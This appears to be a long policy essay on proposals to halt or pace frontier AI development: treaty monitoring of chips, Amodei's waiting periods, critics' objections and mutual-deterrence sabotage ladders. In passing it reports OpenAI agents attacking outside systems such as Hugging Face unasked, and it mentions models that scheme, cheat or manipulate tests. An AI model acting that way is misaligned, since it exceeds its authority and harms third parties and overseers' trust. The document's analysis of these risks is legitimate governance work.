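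Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips to fit the limits on training. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, whereas 10,000 would reach 10²⁴ in little more than a day. They would therefore look for the biggest clusters first, and monitor those above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest could take two years, which is hard to reconcile with the 120 days in the treaty text. The schedule also leaves an early gap, because a cluster of 5,000 chips could finish a banned run in two and a half days, a week before its day-10 deadline for monitoring.

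### Countries that stay out, cheat or leave

Scher and colleagues expect nearly all countries to join if the United States and China do. Countries that stayed out would struggle to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, because members would normally refuse to sell. They might still be able to rent computing time in monitored data centres. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status complicates membership. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

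If one member suspected another of cheating, it could demand an explanation within five days and then go to the council. The council could order closer monitoring, make the offender give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres, and they could target any country, member or not. The country taking action would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat had gone, and other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the cyberattack that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

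These rules would work better against a small country than against either founder. The council decides by consensus, so China or the United States could block a finding that it had cheated. Any member with credible evidence may take protective action without waiting for the council, so enforcement between the founders would depend on what each was prepared to do to the other. The final step would be an attack on a nuclear power's data centres. A country outside the agreement would also have made no promise not to retaliate.

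A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to disable or give up its registered chips and chip-making equipment, and it could still face protective action afterwards. A superpower that wanted to leave to race ahead would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

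### Would the limits catch harmless uses?

FLOP measure how much computing a training run takes, not whether the resulting model is dangerous, so a large model for finding new medicines could exceed the same limit as a large general-purpose model. The rule on chips is broader still because it covers every supercomputer, including those that do no AI work.

Scher and colleagues reply that most harmless activity could continue. People could still use existing models, and very few individuals own chips worth $500,000. Supercomputers could keep running under supervision. The Technical Body could exempt safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considered safe, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs work to clearly exclude things like spellcheckers.

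This is a good answer for hobbyists and people who are happy with the models they have. It is less convincing for researchers, since 16 H100s is about what a well-funded university lab owns. Each of the two rival governments could also veto an exemption, so Beijing could block an American medical model for reasons unrelated to safety, and Washington could do the same to a Chinese one. And the agreement would deliberately prevent better general-purpose models, even though many of their uses would be harmless. Scher and colleagues accept the loss of those benefits.

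The promise that people could go on using existing models has also become harder to keep. When Scher and colleagues wrote the agreement, those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that newer models already speed up AI research considerably. Scher and colleagues say that once AI can do a substantial part of AI development, governments will have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive. An agreement signed now might have to include some controls on use from the start.

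### How the halt would end

The agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt could last for decades. They suggest that governments might lift it once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that the methods would work on a superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, cautious development project under global monitoring. The treaty text includes none of these conditions. It provides for a review conference every three years and lets the council amend the agreement by consensus, so in practice the halt would end when the United States and China both wanted it to.

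Critics can fairly object that this test is unclear. Nobody has specified how many years of success would be enough, or which experts would have to agree. The Future of Life Institute's conditions and the "compelling evidence" in the 2023 draft have the same problem.

Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare for a long halt and can shorten it if alignment turns out to be easier. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Governments would also need time to deal with other problems, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

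That is why the agreement should not expire on a fixed date, but governments would still need to know what evidence to look for. The halt would make that evidence harder to get, because researchers could gather it only from models the agreement allowed. If some faults appear only in much more capable systems, as Yudkowsky argues, years of success with weaker ones would not show that the more capable ones are safe. The monitored project could help by increasing capabilities in small steps and testing at each one, but somebody would still have to decide when to take the next step.

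A vague test for ending the halt could lead governments to end it too late or too early. A government that was behind in AI could prolong the halt by saying that the science was not ready, to stop its rival from pulling ahead. Two governments under economic pressure could decide that the science was ready when it wasn't.

The objection weakens the idea that a halt would be temporary more than it weakens the case for starting one. Without a halt, companies would still have to decide whether their methods were good enough for superintelligence, with no clearer test, less time and more to gain from saying yes. But a country thinking of joining should assume that the halt could last indefinitely.

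## The case for slowing down by agreement

Many people who worry about how fast AI is advancing favour pacing it over a government halt. Under pacing, there would be no limit on how capable models could become, but developers would train more capable ones slowly enough for alignment and security work to keep up.

Amodei has become the best-known advocate of pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he describes it as making sure that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm that they have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that a pause might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would deprive the world of AI's benefits, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed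 this.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing to 50, when he thinks the only sensible thing is to stop the car. After the second essay, he decided that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. The comparison holds if catastrophe comes without warning. If more capable models cause small accidents before large ones, slower development gives developers a better chance of noticing the danger in time. So the choice between pacing and a halt depends partly on whether developers will get to learn from failures they can survive, which is the question that divides Garriga-Alonso from Yudkowsky.

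### A letter from inside the companies

A company or country that slows down alone may fall behind. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" that could slow or even pause AI development, as Scientific American reported. The company gave few specifics, but it pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. It said that the leading labs would all have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the call was genuine and thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed.

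The next month, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later reached 1,386. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

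The signatories included Amodei, Olah and Leike of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz relays a rough count, based on LinkedIn figures, that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind. The share was much higher among the most senior people. The letter is therefore good evidence that many of the people closest to the work are worried, though it doesn't show much about what a typical employee thinks.

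The letter was easier to sign because it asked only for tools. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to plan for one. Leo Gao, a safety researcher at the same company, thought people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Soares thought the letter was decent by 2024 standards but too soft. He pointed out that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was 2–20% or 90%.

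Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the people running these companies "could just stop". This is a fair reply to the claim that companies can do nothing alone, since OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. But a company that stopped for years would lose its place to a competitor, and the world might be no safer. The letter was about delays on that scale, which no single company can bring about.

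### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei went further than the letter and called for an immediate slowdown, for two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been doing much more of the work of building the next AI, and progress had sped up drastically. That same summer, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. Amodei thought more capable agents with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage.

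His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each leading company gives a team of outsiders, such as METR, roughly the access an employee has. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished models. Banks already work alongside government supervisors in a similar way.
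2. *Coordination among democracies.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, mentioned antitrust law as one obstacle.
3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

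Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. This step matters most for any later agreement, because a promise to slow down is worth little if nobody outside the company can check whether it has slowed down. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceX responded favourably within hours, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

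Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition encourages companies to take risks, but did not want the industry to police itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit agreed among the leading companies could also protect them from newcomers. These concerns don't make pacing a bad idea, but they are a reason for somebody other than the companies to set the pace.

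### The legislative outline

In his November essay, Amodei proposes a larger role for the government. A federal law would cover companies whose models are at or near the frontier of capability. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a model's release, or even its internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would also block models that crossed set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

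Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both points but rejects Amodei's underlying idea that careful management and moderate caution can make the risks of superintelligence very small.

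The most novel proposal is a waiting period. A company that trained a model much more capable than its predecessors would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without any human involvement or understanding, but he does not want to ban the ordinary ways companies already use AI in research, such as writing code to filter data. A waiting period avoids having to draw an exact line between the two.

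annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how such a rule might operate. The developer saves a copy of the model and sends an auditor its hash, a short code that identifies those exact weights. For the next *X* days, staff may use that copy only for safety testing. They may carry on training it in the meantime, because a ban on further training would encourage developers to save fewer copies for testing. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one copy early to deal with a specific incident.

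The hardest part of the rule is deciding which models it covers. A developer might claim that a new model was only slightly better than the last one, and annawang's scheme would penalize the developer if that turned out to be wrong. A developer could also make many improvements, each too small to trigger a wait. The scheme therefore compares each model with the last one that completed its wait, so small improvements eventually add up to enough to trigger a new one.

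### How much time would this gain?

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the delay could last longer if progress by January was not good enough.

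The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks its model slightly understates this effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

Starting one training run six weeks later delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, because their arrival depends mainly on research, which Anthropic has not stopped. Its researchers can keep looking for better methods with the models they already have, then use those methods when the run begins. They do lose the extra help that the new model would have given them during those six weeks.

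A simplified example shows how small that loss can be. Suppose the new model would make research 6% faster. Work that takes researchers 42 days without it would take about 39.6 days with it, so they lose about 2.4 days. If the model doubled research speed, they would lose 21 days.

This also explains why a 14-day wait can matter more than a six-week delay. The wait applies again to each new model, and it applies when AI is doing most of the research and each model may speed it up a great deal. If each model doubled the speed of research, every 14-day wait would cost seven days, and four of them would cost four weeks. The published estimates, which come from a much more detailed model, are of similar size:

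| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |

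Lifland stresses that the figures for the longer wait are very uncertain. They also rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They point out that Amodei's proposals would not provide the "extra year or two" he hoped for in his September essay. An agency could lengthen the wait, so this criticism applies more to its initial length than to waiting periods as a method.

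The 2 to 3 days also leave out part of what Anthropic did. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a comment on that post, Dearnaley pointed to the researchers Anthropic was moving from capabilities to safety. According to Parekh, dozens had already moved and over 100 more were moving, including some of the most senior. These moves could bring forward the date when alignment methods are good enough (*A*), even if they hardly change the date when AI becomes dangerous (*C*).

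### What the time is worth

How much extra time helps depends on what researchers could discover in it. Suppose that alignment breakthroughs arrive at random, at a constant average rate of *r* per year. Divide *W* years into *n* short, equal periods. The chance of a breakthrough in any one of them is about *rW*/*n*, so the chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − *rW*/*n*)ⁿ. As the periods get shorter, this approaches e^(−*rW*). The chance of at least one breakthrough in *W* years is therefore

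1 − e^(−*rW*).

| Extra time | Chance if *r* = 0.05 | Chance if *r* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days | 0.03% | 0.07% |
| 126 days | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| 1 year | 5% | 10% |
| 3 years | 14% | 26% |
| 10 years | 39% | 63% |

A rate of 0.05 means one breakthrough every 20 years on average. This figure is illustrative, since nobody knows the true rate. But the formula shows that effort can substitute for time. Doubling the rate for three years raises the chance of a breakthrough from 14% to 26%, the same as waiting six years at the original rate. A slowdown that also moved researchers into alignment would both add time and raise the rate.

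The formula covers only breakthroughs. If alignment advances through many small gains, as Garriga-Alonso expects, an extra year adds another year of those gains even without a breakthrough. That could be decisive if alignment methods would otherwise be a few months late, but nearly useless if they would be twenty years late.

The model fails if progress depends on having more capable AI systems to study. During a halt, researchers might learn most of what the existing systems can teach them and then slow down. If *r* stayed at 0.05 for three years and then fell to zero, a ten-year halt would give the same 14% chance as a three-year one. Pacing has an advantage in that case, because researchers keep getting new systems and have longer to examine each one.

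Amodei thinks the pause that some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk. In the formula, *r* was close to zero in 2023 and is much higher now.

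It is plausible that a slowdown would be more useful later, when researchers have more capable models to study, since much of the best recent evidence on alignment comes from experiments on models that can scheme or cheat. But the same argument could justify putting off a slowdown indefinitely, because the models of 2028 will probably teach researchers more than today's. The best time to slow down would be just before models become dangerous, and nobody knows when that is.

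### Terms that China might accept

The United States can slow down alone only as long as its lead lasts. Amodei estimates that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland and colleagues think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so they expect an international agreement will be necessary. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, they would have American companies resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

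China may find an agreement on pacing harder to accept than a halt. A halt at a shared ceiling would let Chinese developers catch up once they reached it. But if Chinese models were nine months behind and both countries slowed to half speed, the gap in capability would stay the same, and Chinese developers would need 18 months instead of nine to reach the current American level. Amodei wants pacing to preserve the American lead, and wants to keep controls on chip exports while seeking China's cooperation. Chinese leaders might reasonably see that as asking China to stay behind.

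In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten restrictions on trade, or "trade throttling", to obtain a mutual deal. This approach needs both the threat, which would make refusing more costly, and the mutual terms, which would make accepting more attractive. China would have little reason to sign if the restrictions would stay in place either way, and it might not believe a threat that would also hurt American businesses. It could also restrict trade in return, so a failed threat might leave the two countries further from an agreement.

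Shlomit Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two governments could agree in advance on warning signs that dangerous capabilities are approaching faster than safeguards can keep up, and on which development work would slow or pause if those signs appeared. They would not negotiate over speed itself. Wagman thinks they are unlikely to agree soon on surveillance, military uses or the values AI should serve, but that neither gains from losing control of an AI system or from AI that enables a biological catastrophe.

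The signs might include a rapid rise in how much AI research AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in a developer's use of compute. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but thinks it would suffice to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences bad enough, that each side would do better by complying.

Such a pact would be easier to sign than an immediate slowdown, because neither side would have to slow down until a warning sign appeared. Once one did, the country in the lead would have the most to lose by slowing down and would be tempted to dispute that the sign had appeared. Some of the signs are hard to measure even with a company's cooperation. If the two governments had chosen a doubling of research speed as their trigger, METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold increase for Anthropic would have fallen just short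 of it, but its upper figure of threefold would have been well above it.

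## The case against international limits on AI development

Critics of international limits make two separate claims. One is that limits cannot work, because some company or country would refuse them or cheat. The other is that limits would do harm even if everyone complied. Many people believe both, but the claims need different answers. Stricter inspections, for example, would make a limit easier to enforce but would alarm anyone who fears powerful inspectors.

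### Why limits might fail

AI may be safer if all the companies developing it slow down together, but a company that slows alone may lose its business to the rest, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. About 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, according to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, and AI stocks fell within days after the two companies' chief executives called for slower progress in September.

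In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider a plan in which countries would stop developing AI once tests showed that a model had a dangerous ability, such as hacking. They expect the plan to fail because militaries want those abilities. Without a way to check, each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), by Leicht and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, Leicht warns that if even one major developer defects from a limit, almost as much risk remains.

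David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, thinks restraint would give China the lead. After the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed well in July 2026, Sacks argued that America should win in AI the way it won the internet, through "permissionless innovation" with rules targeted at particular risks (Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026)).

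The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* doubts that a treaty would help. There were five recognised nuclear powers when countries ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and four more countries have acquired the bomb since. The article credits American protection, more than the treaty, for keeping most American allies from building their own. It also reports that Chinese hackers have used a freely downloadable model against Taiwanese government websites, and argues that no sane leader would now give up advanced cybersecurity tools.

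Supporters of limits accept that much of this is true without an agreement. The employees who signed the July letter cited competitive pressure as a reason for governments to act. If each company would slow down provided the others did, the main obstacle is that none can be sure the others will, and an enforceable agreement could give them that assurance. Companies can also resist pressure from investors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that safety concerns would delay its share sale. Sacks's argument is much stronger against slowing down alone than against slowing down together. Sacks may also exaggerate the race, since Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* finds evidence that Americans have misread China's priorities in AI.

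Supporters of limits argue that cheating would be difficult because AI needs chips that few companies can make. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two governments could order chipmakers to supply only licensed customers. The project estimates that they could also trace 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records would lead to many of the others. The remaining 1.5% could still matter. If the world had, say, 20 million advanced chips, 300,000 would be unaccounted for, though a cheat would have to gather and power them unnoticed.

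The nuclear record doesn't clearly support the critics either. Four new nuclear powers in more than fifty years is not many. If American power was the main reason there were so few, the lesson may be that limits need powerful countries to enforce them. Enforcement is easier against small countries than between the United States and China.

Evidence on whether inspectors could find a hidden project before it became dangerous would settle much of this argument. So would a change of position by Beijing, which dismissed the September calls as "fearmongering". Singer thinks China's position may well change if its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, was similarly cautious that month, warning in the full headline of *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) against ruling the two leaders out.

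### The cost of delay

Amodei wants to slow AI development but acknowledges that doing so could do harm. In his September essay, he says AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a limit delays such cures, people will die who would otherwise have lived.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in 30 million more deaths. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so by a rough calculation, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.37 percentage points (30 million ÷ 8.2 billion). If the extra year brought a 5% chance of a breakthrough that removed the risk of extinction entirely, the delay would be worth it whenever the original risk was above about 7%.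 Dalrymple's estimate of 5–8% includes values above and below that threshold.

The assumptions are generous to both sides, since AI might prevent far fewer deaths at first and one breakthrough might not remove the danger. The calculation also leaves out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for delay. Still, it shows why people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% can reach opposite conclusions about delay, even when they consider the same sick patients.

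In the discussion of *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, critics similarly argue that stopping AI would shut off the source of nearly all economic growth. The other side replies that even if AI stopped getting smarter in 2027, growth would still rise comfortably above 5% a year as people found new uses for it, for example in robotics. Under Plan A, economic growth would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

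These forecasts are speculative, but the reply that limits on new models would not stop people from using old ones is a good one. The loss would depend on how quickly the old models stop producing new benefits. If drug companies were still making important discoveries with a model three years after its release, waiting for a better one would do less harm than the critics fear.

### Would limits protect today's leading companies?

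Sacks calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that a company gets the government to write rules that suit it. Sacks argues that a large company with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but the many small businesses that make custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

He has made this charge since at least October 2025, when he accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of running a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were not faking their concern. That only partly answers the charge, because a sincere person can still propose a rule that shuts out competitors.

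A better answer is to exempt small developers. The Decoder reported that Clark has argued for simple rules with thresholds that protect startups, and Amodei's proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Sacks's point about small custom models hardly applies to a law like that. It applies more to a newcomer that grows large enough to challenge the leaders and then has to pay all the costs of compliance at once. Exemptions also carry a risk. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

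International limits might help or hurt the leading companies, depending on how the limits are designed. As with China, a shared ceiling would suit companies that are behind better than pacing would. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) notes in its headline that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation, but an industry can thrive with very few companies in it. It would help to know what share of its budget a company just above the threshold would spend on compliance, and whether newcomers keep reaching the frontier once the rules apply.

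### Karpf's objection

Karpf also distrusts Anthropic's proposals. While Sacks thinks Amodei wants too much regulation, Karpf thinks audits and coordination with China could be good ideas but objects to the heads of AI companies designing them.

Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. The law requires banks to have supervisors in their offices and backs this with heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would sit beside staff who earn far more; Karpf has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who earned a fifth of that would eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earned as much, the money would probably come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to the auditor Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud it failed to stop.

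In his November essay, Amodei answers part of this by calling for a law that would require evaluators at every frontier company. Such a law would not remove evaluators' temptation to take a better-paid job with the company they are evaluating. But METR and Redwood Research published an account of how OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, so outsiders can sometimes publish things that embarrass a company. It would be worth recording how often evaluators do this, who pays them and where they work next.

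### Concentrated power

An effective limit needs inspectors, and their job would grow over time. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, it will be 243 times lower (3⁵) after five years, and 16 chips could do what takes about 3,900 today. Inspectors would have to control ever smaller computers or police the research that makes training more efficient. Some critics expect that governments would eventually seize powerful home computers and monitor internet traffic.

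Another concern is who would control the inspectors. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the United States and China would each have a veto, which guards against a single world authority but gives two governments enormous influence over everyone else's technology. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critic of Plan A worries that the two might begin with the published plan and then switch to a more authoritarian version. A defender accepts this but replies that the other proposed plans carry the same risk.

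Supporters of limits argue that a race is more likely to concentrate power. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the only state with superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime impossible to remove. Under the plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026), "multiple companies across multiple countries" would instead advance slowly together. Whether a race or a powerful inspectorate is more dangerous depends on how close the race would stay. The inspectorate could be the greater danger if several countries remained nearly level, since none would gain a monopoly, but the leader of the race would be the greater danger if recursive self-improvement let a small lead grow quickly.

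### Chips that pile up during a pause

A pause may let unused computing power build up, which researchers call an overhang. When the pause ends, developers could use it all at once, so AI might advance more abruptly than if nobody had paused. *AI pause will likely backfire* lists this risk along with two others: alignment researchers would have to work with weaker models, and capabilities research might move underground or to countries with looser rules.

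Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* puts numbers on the worry. Plan A would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 while chip production continued. Total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, the runaway stage of recursive self-improvement, about five times faster. With *c* times as much compute, the speed-up is therefore

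5^(log₁₀ *c*).

If the deal collapsed in 2033, *c* would be 100 and the explosion would go 25 times faster, so one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, *c* would be 10,000 and the explosion would go about 600 times faster, taking less than a day.

This is a serious objection to an agreement that lets chips accumulate, but a much weaker one if the agreement also caps chip production, as the one proposed by Scher and colleagues could. Plan A has a different remedy, which thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* mentions as "mutually assured compute destruction". Each side would keep its newest computers where the other could reach them, so a government that broke the deal would risk losing the chips it meant to use.

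*Against “argument from overhang risk”* replies more generally that a pause gains time directly and causes an overhang only as a side effect. The side effect would outweigh the gain only if progress rebounded so fast that researchers reached each level of capability knowing less about alignment than they would have without the pause. That could happen, but critics need to show it. Yudkowsky and Soares's website, in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, calls racing ahead to avoid an overhang suicidal, because alignment is too far from a solution.

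AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes the evidence to look for, which is whether a developer that stops larger training runs and later resumes them returns to its old rate of progress or catches up to where it would have been. Anthropic's six-week delay will provide a small test in 2027, though it may be too short for its effect to be distinguished from ordinary variation.

### What critics would do instead

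Many critics of a treaty prefer domestic rules, under which a government has outsiders test its own country's models and audit their developers. Such rules depend on the capacity to carry out the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. Under this framework, CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. If CAISI had too few staff, models could therefore be released before their evaluations were finished. Congress could fix these faults, but it has no authority over developers in China.

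Supporters of an agreement also want domestic rules, since a government can hardly promise other countries a limit that it cannot impose at home. In late September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement by early December. Domestic rules would look more like a substitute for a treaty if foreign developers began to adopt the same standards without one.

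Another alternative is for a country to keep its lead and use it to work on safety. A country nine months ahead could slow down for six months to work on alignment and still be three months ahead. Export controls on chips would protect the lead in the meantime. However, the country can use each month of its lead only once, and spies or freely downloadable models could shrink the lead without warning.

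Lifland and colleagues treat this approach only as a fallback because they expect to need far more time than any lead would provide. Their objection would be much weaker if researchers showed that they could align very capable systems within a year. The most ambitious version is a secretive national project to build superintelligence first. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China could see such a project from space and would be unlikely to wait passively for the United States to finish.

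Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on deterrence instead. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, whether they feared that it would succeed or that its builders would lose control. Knowing this, no country would try. The threatened attacks form a ladder:

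1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers quietly damage the training data, the model's weights or the training process.
3. Open cyberattacks disable power plants or the cooling systems in data centres.
4. As a last resort, missiles destroy data centres, or the conflict spreads to other targets.

They think this already describes the situation between the great powers, because large data centres are easy to attack. Burying one would multiply the construction time by three to five and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make their escalation ladders clear, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

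Mutual deterrence could fail if one side misjudges the other. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that stability requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and the ability to sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better surveillance and cybersecurity could make quiet sabotage impossible, leaving only the threat of missiles. It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues fear fully autonomous AI research above all, but companies are automating research gradually, so a rival could strike too early or keep waiting for a clearer sign.

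A treaty could help clarify what would trigger an attack by stating a limit in advance and giving an accused country the chance to explain itself. In practice, treaties and deterrence overlap. Scher and colleagues' treaty ultimately relies on the same kinds of attack for enforcement, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest formal understandings against fortifying data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Both approaches also depend on good intelligence, although a government needs less proof to sabotage a project than to persuade other countries that someone has broken a treaty. If American and Chinese agencies cannot monitor each other's most advanced projects, deterrence will fail for much the same reason its advocates expect a treaty to fail.

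## How often science advances suddenly

Extra time helps more if breakthroughs are common. Nobody knows how common they are in alignment, because the field is young and has no agreed measure of progress. A few researchers have searched the longer records of older technologies for sudden jumps.

### Counting the jumps

The most detailed search for sudden advances is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which AI Impacts, a small research group, kept updating until 2020. The group studied 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing. For each new record, it calculated how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate.

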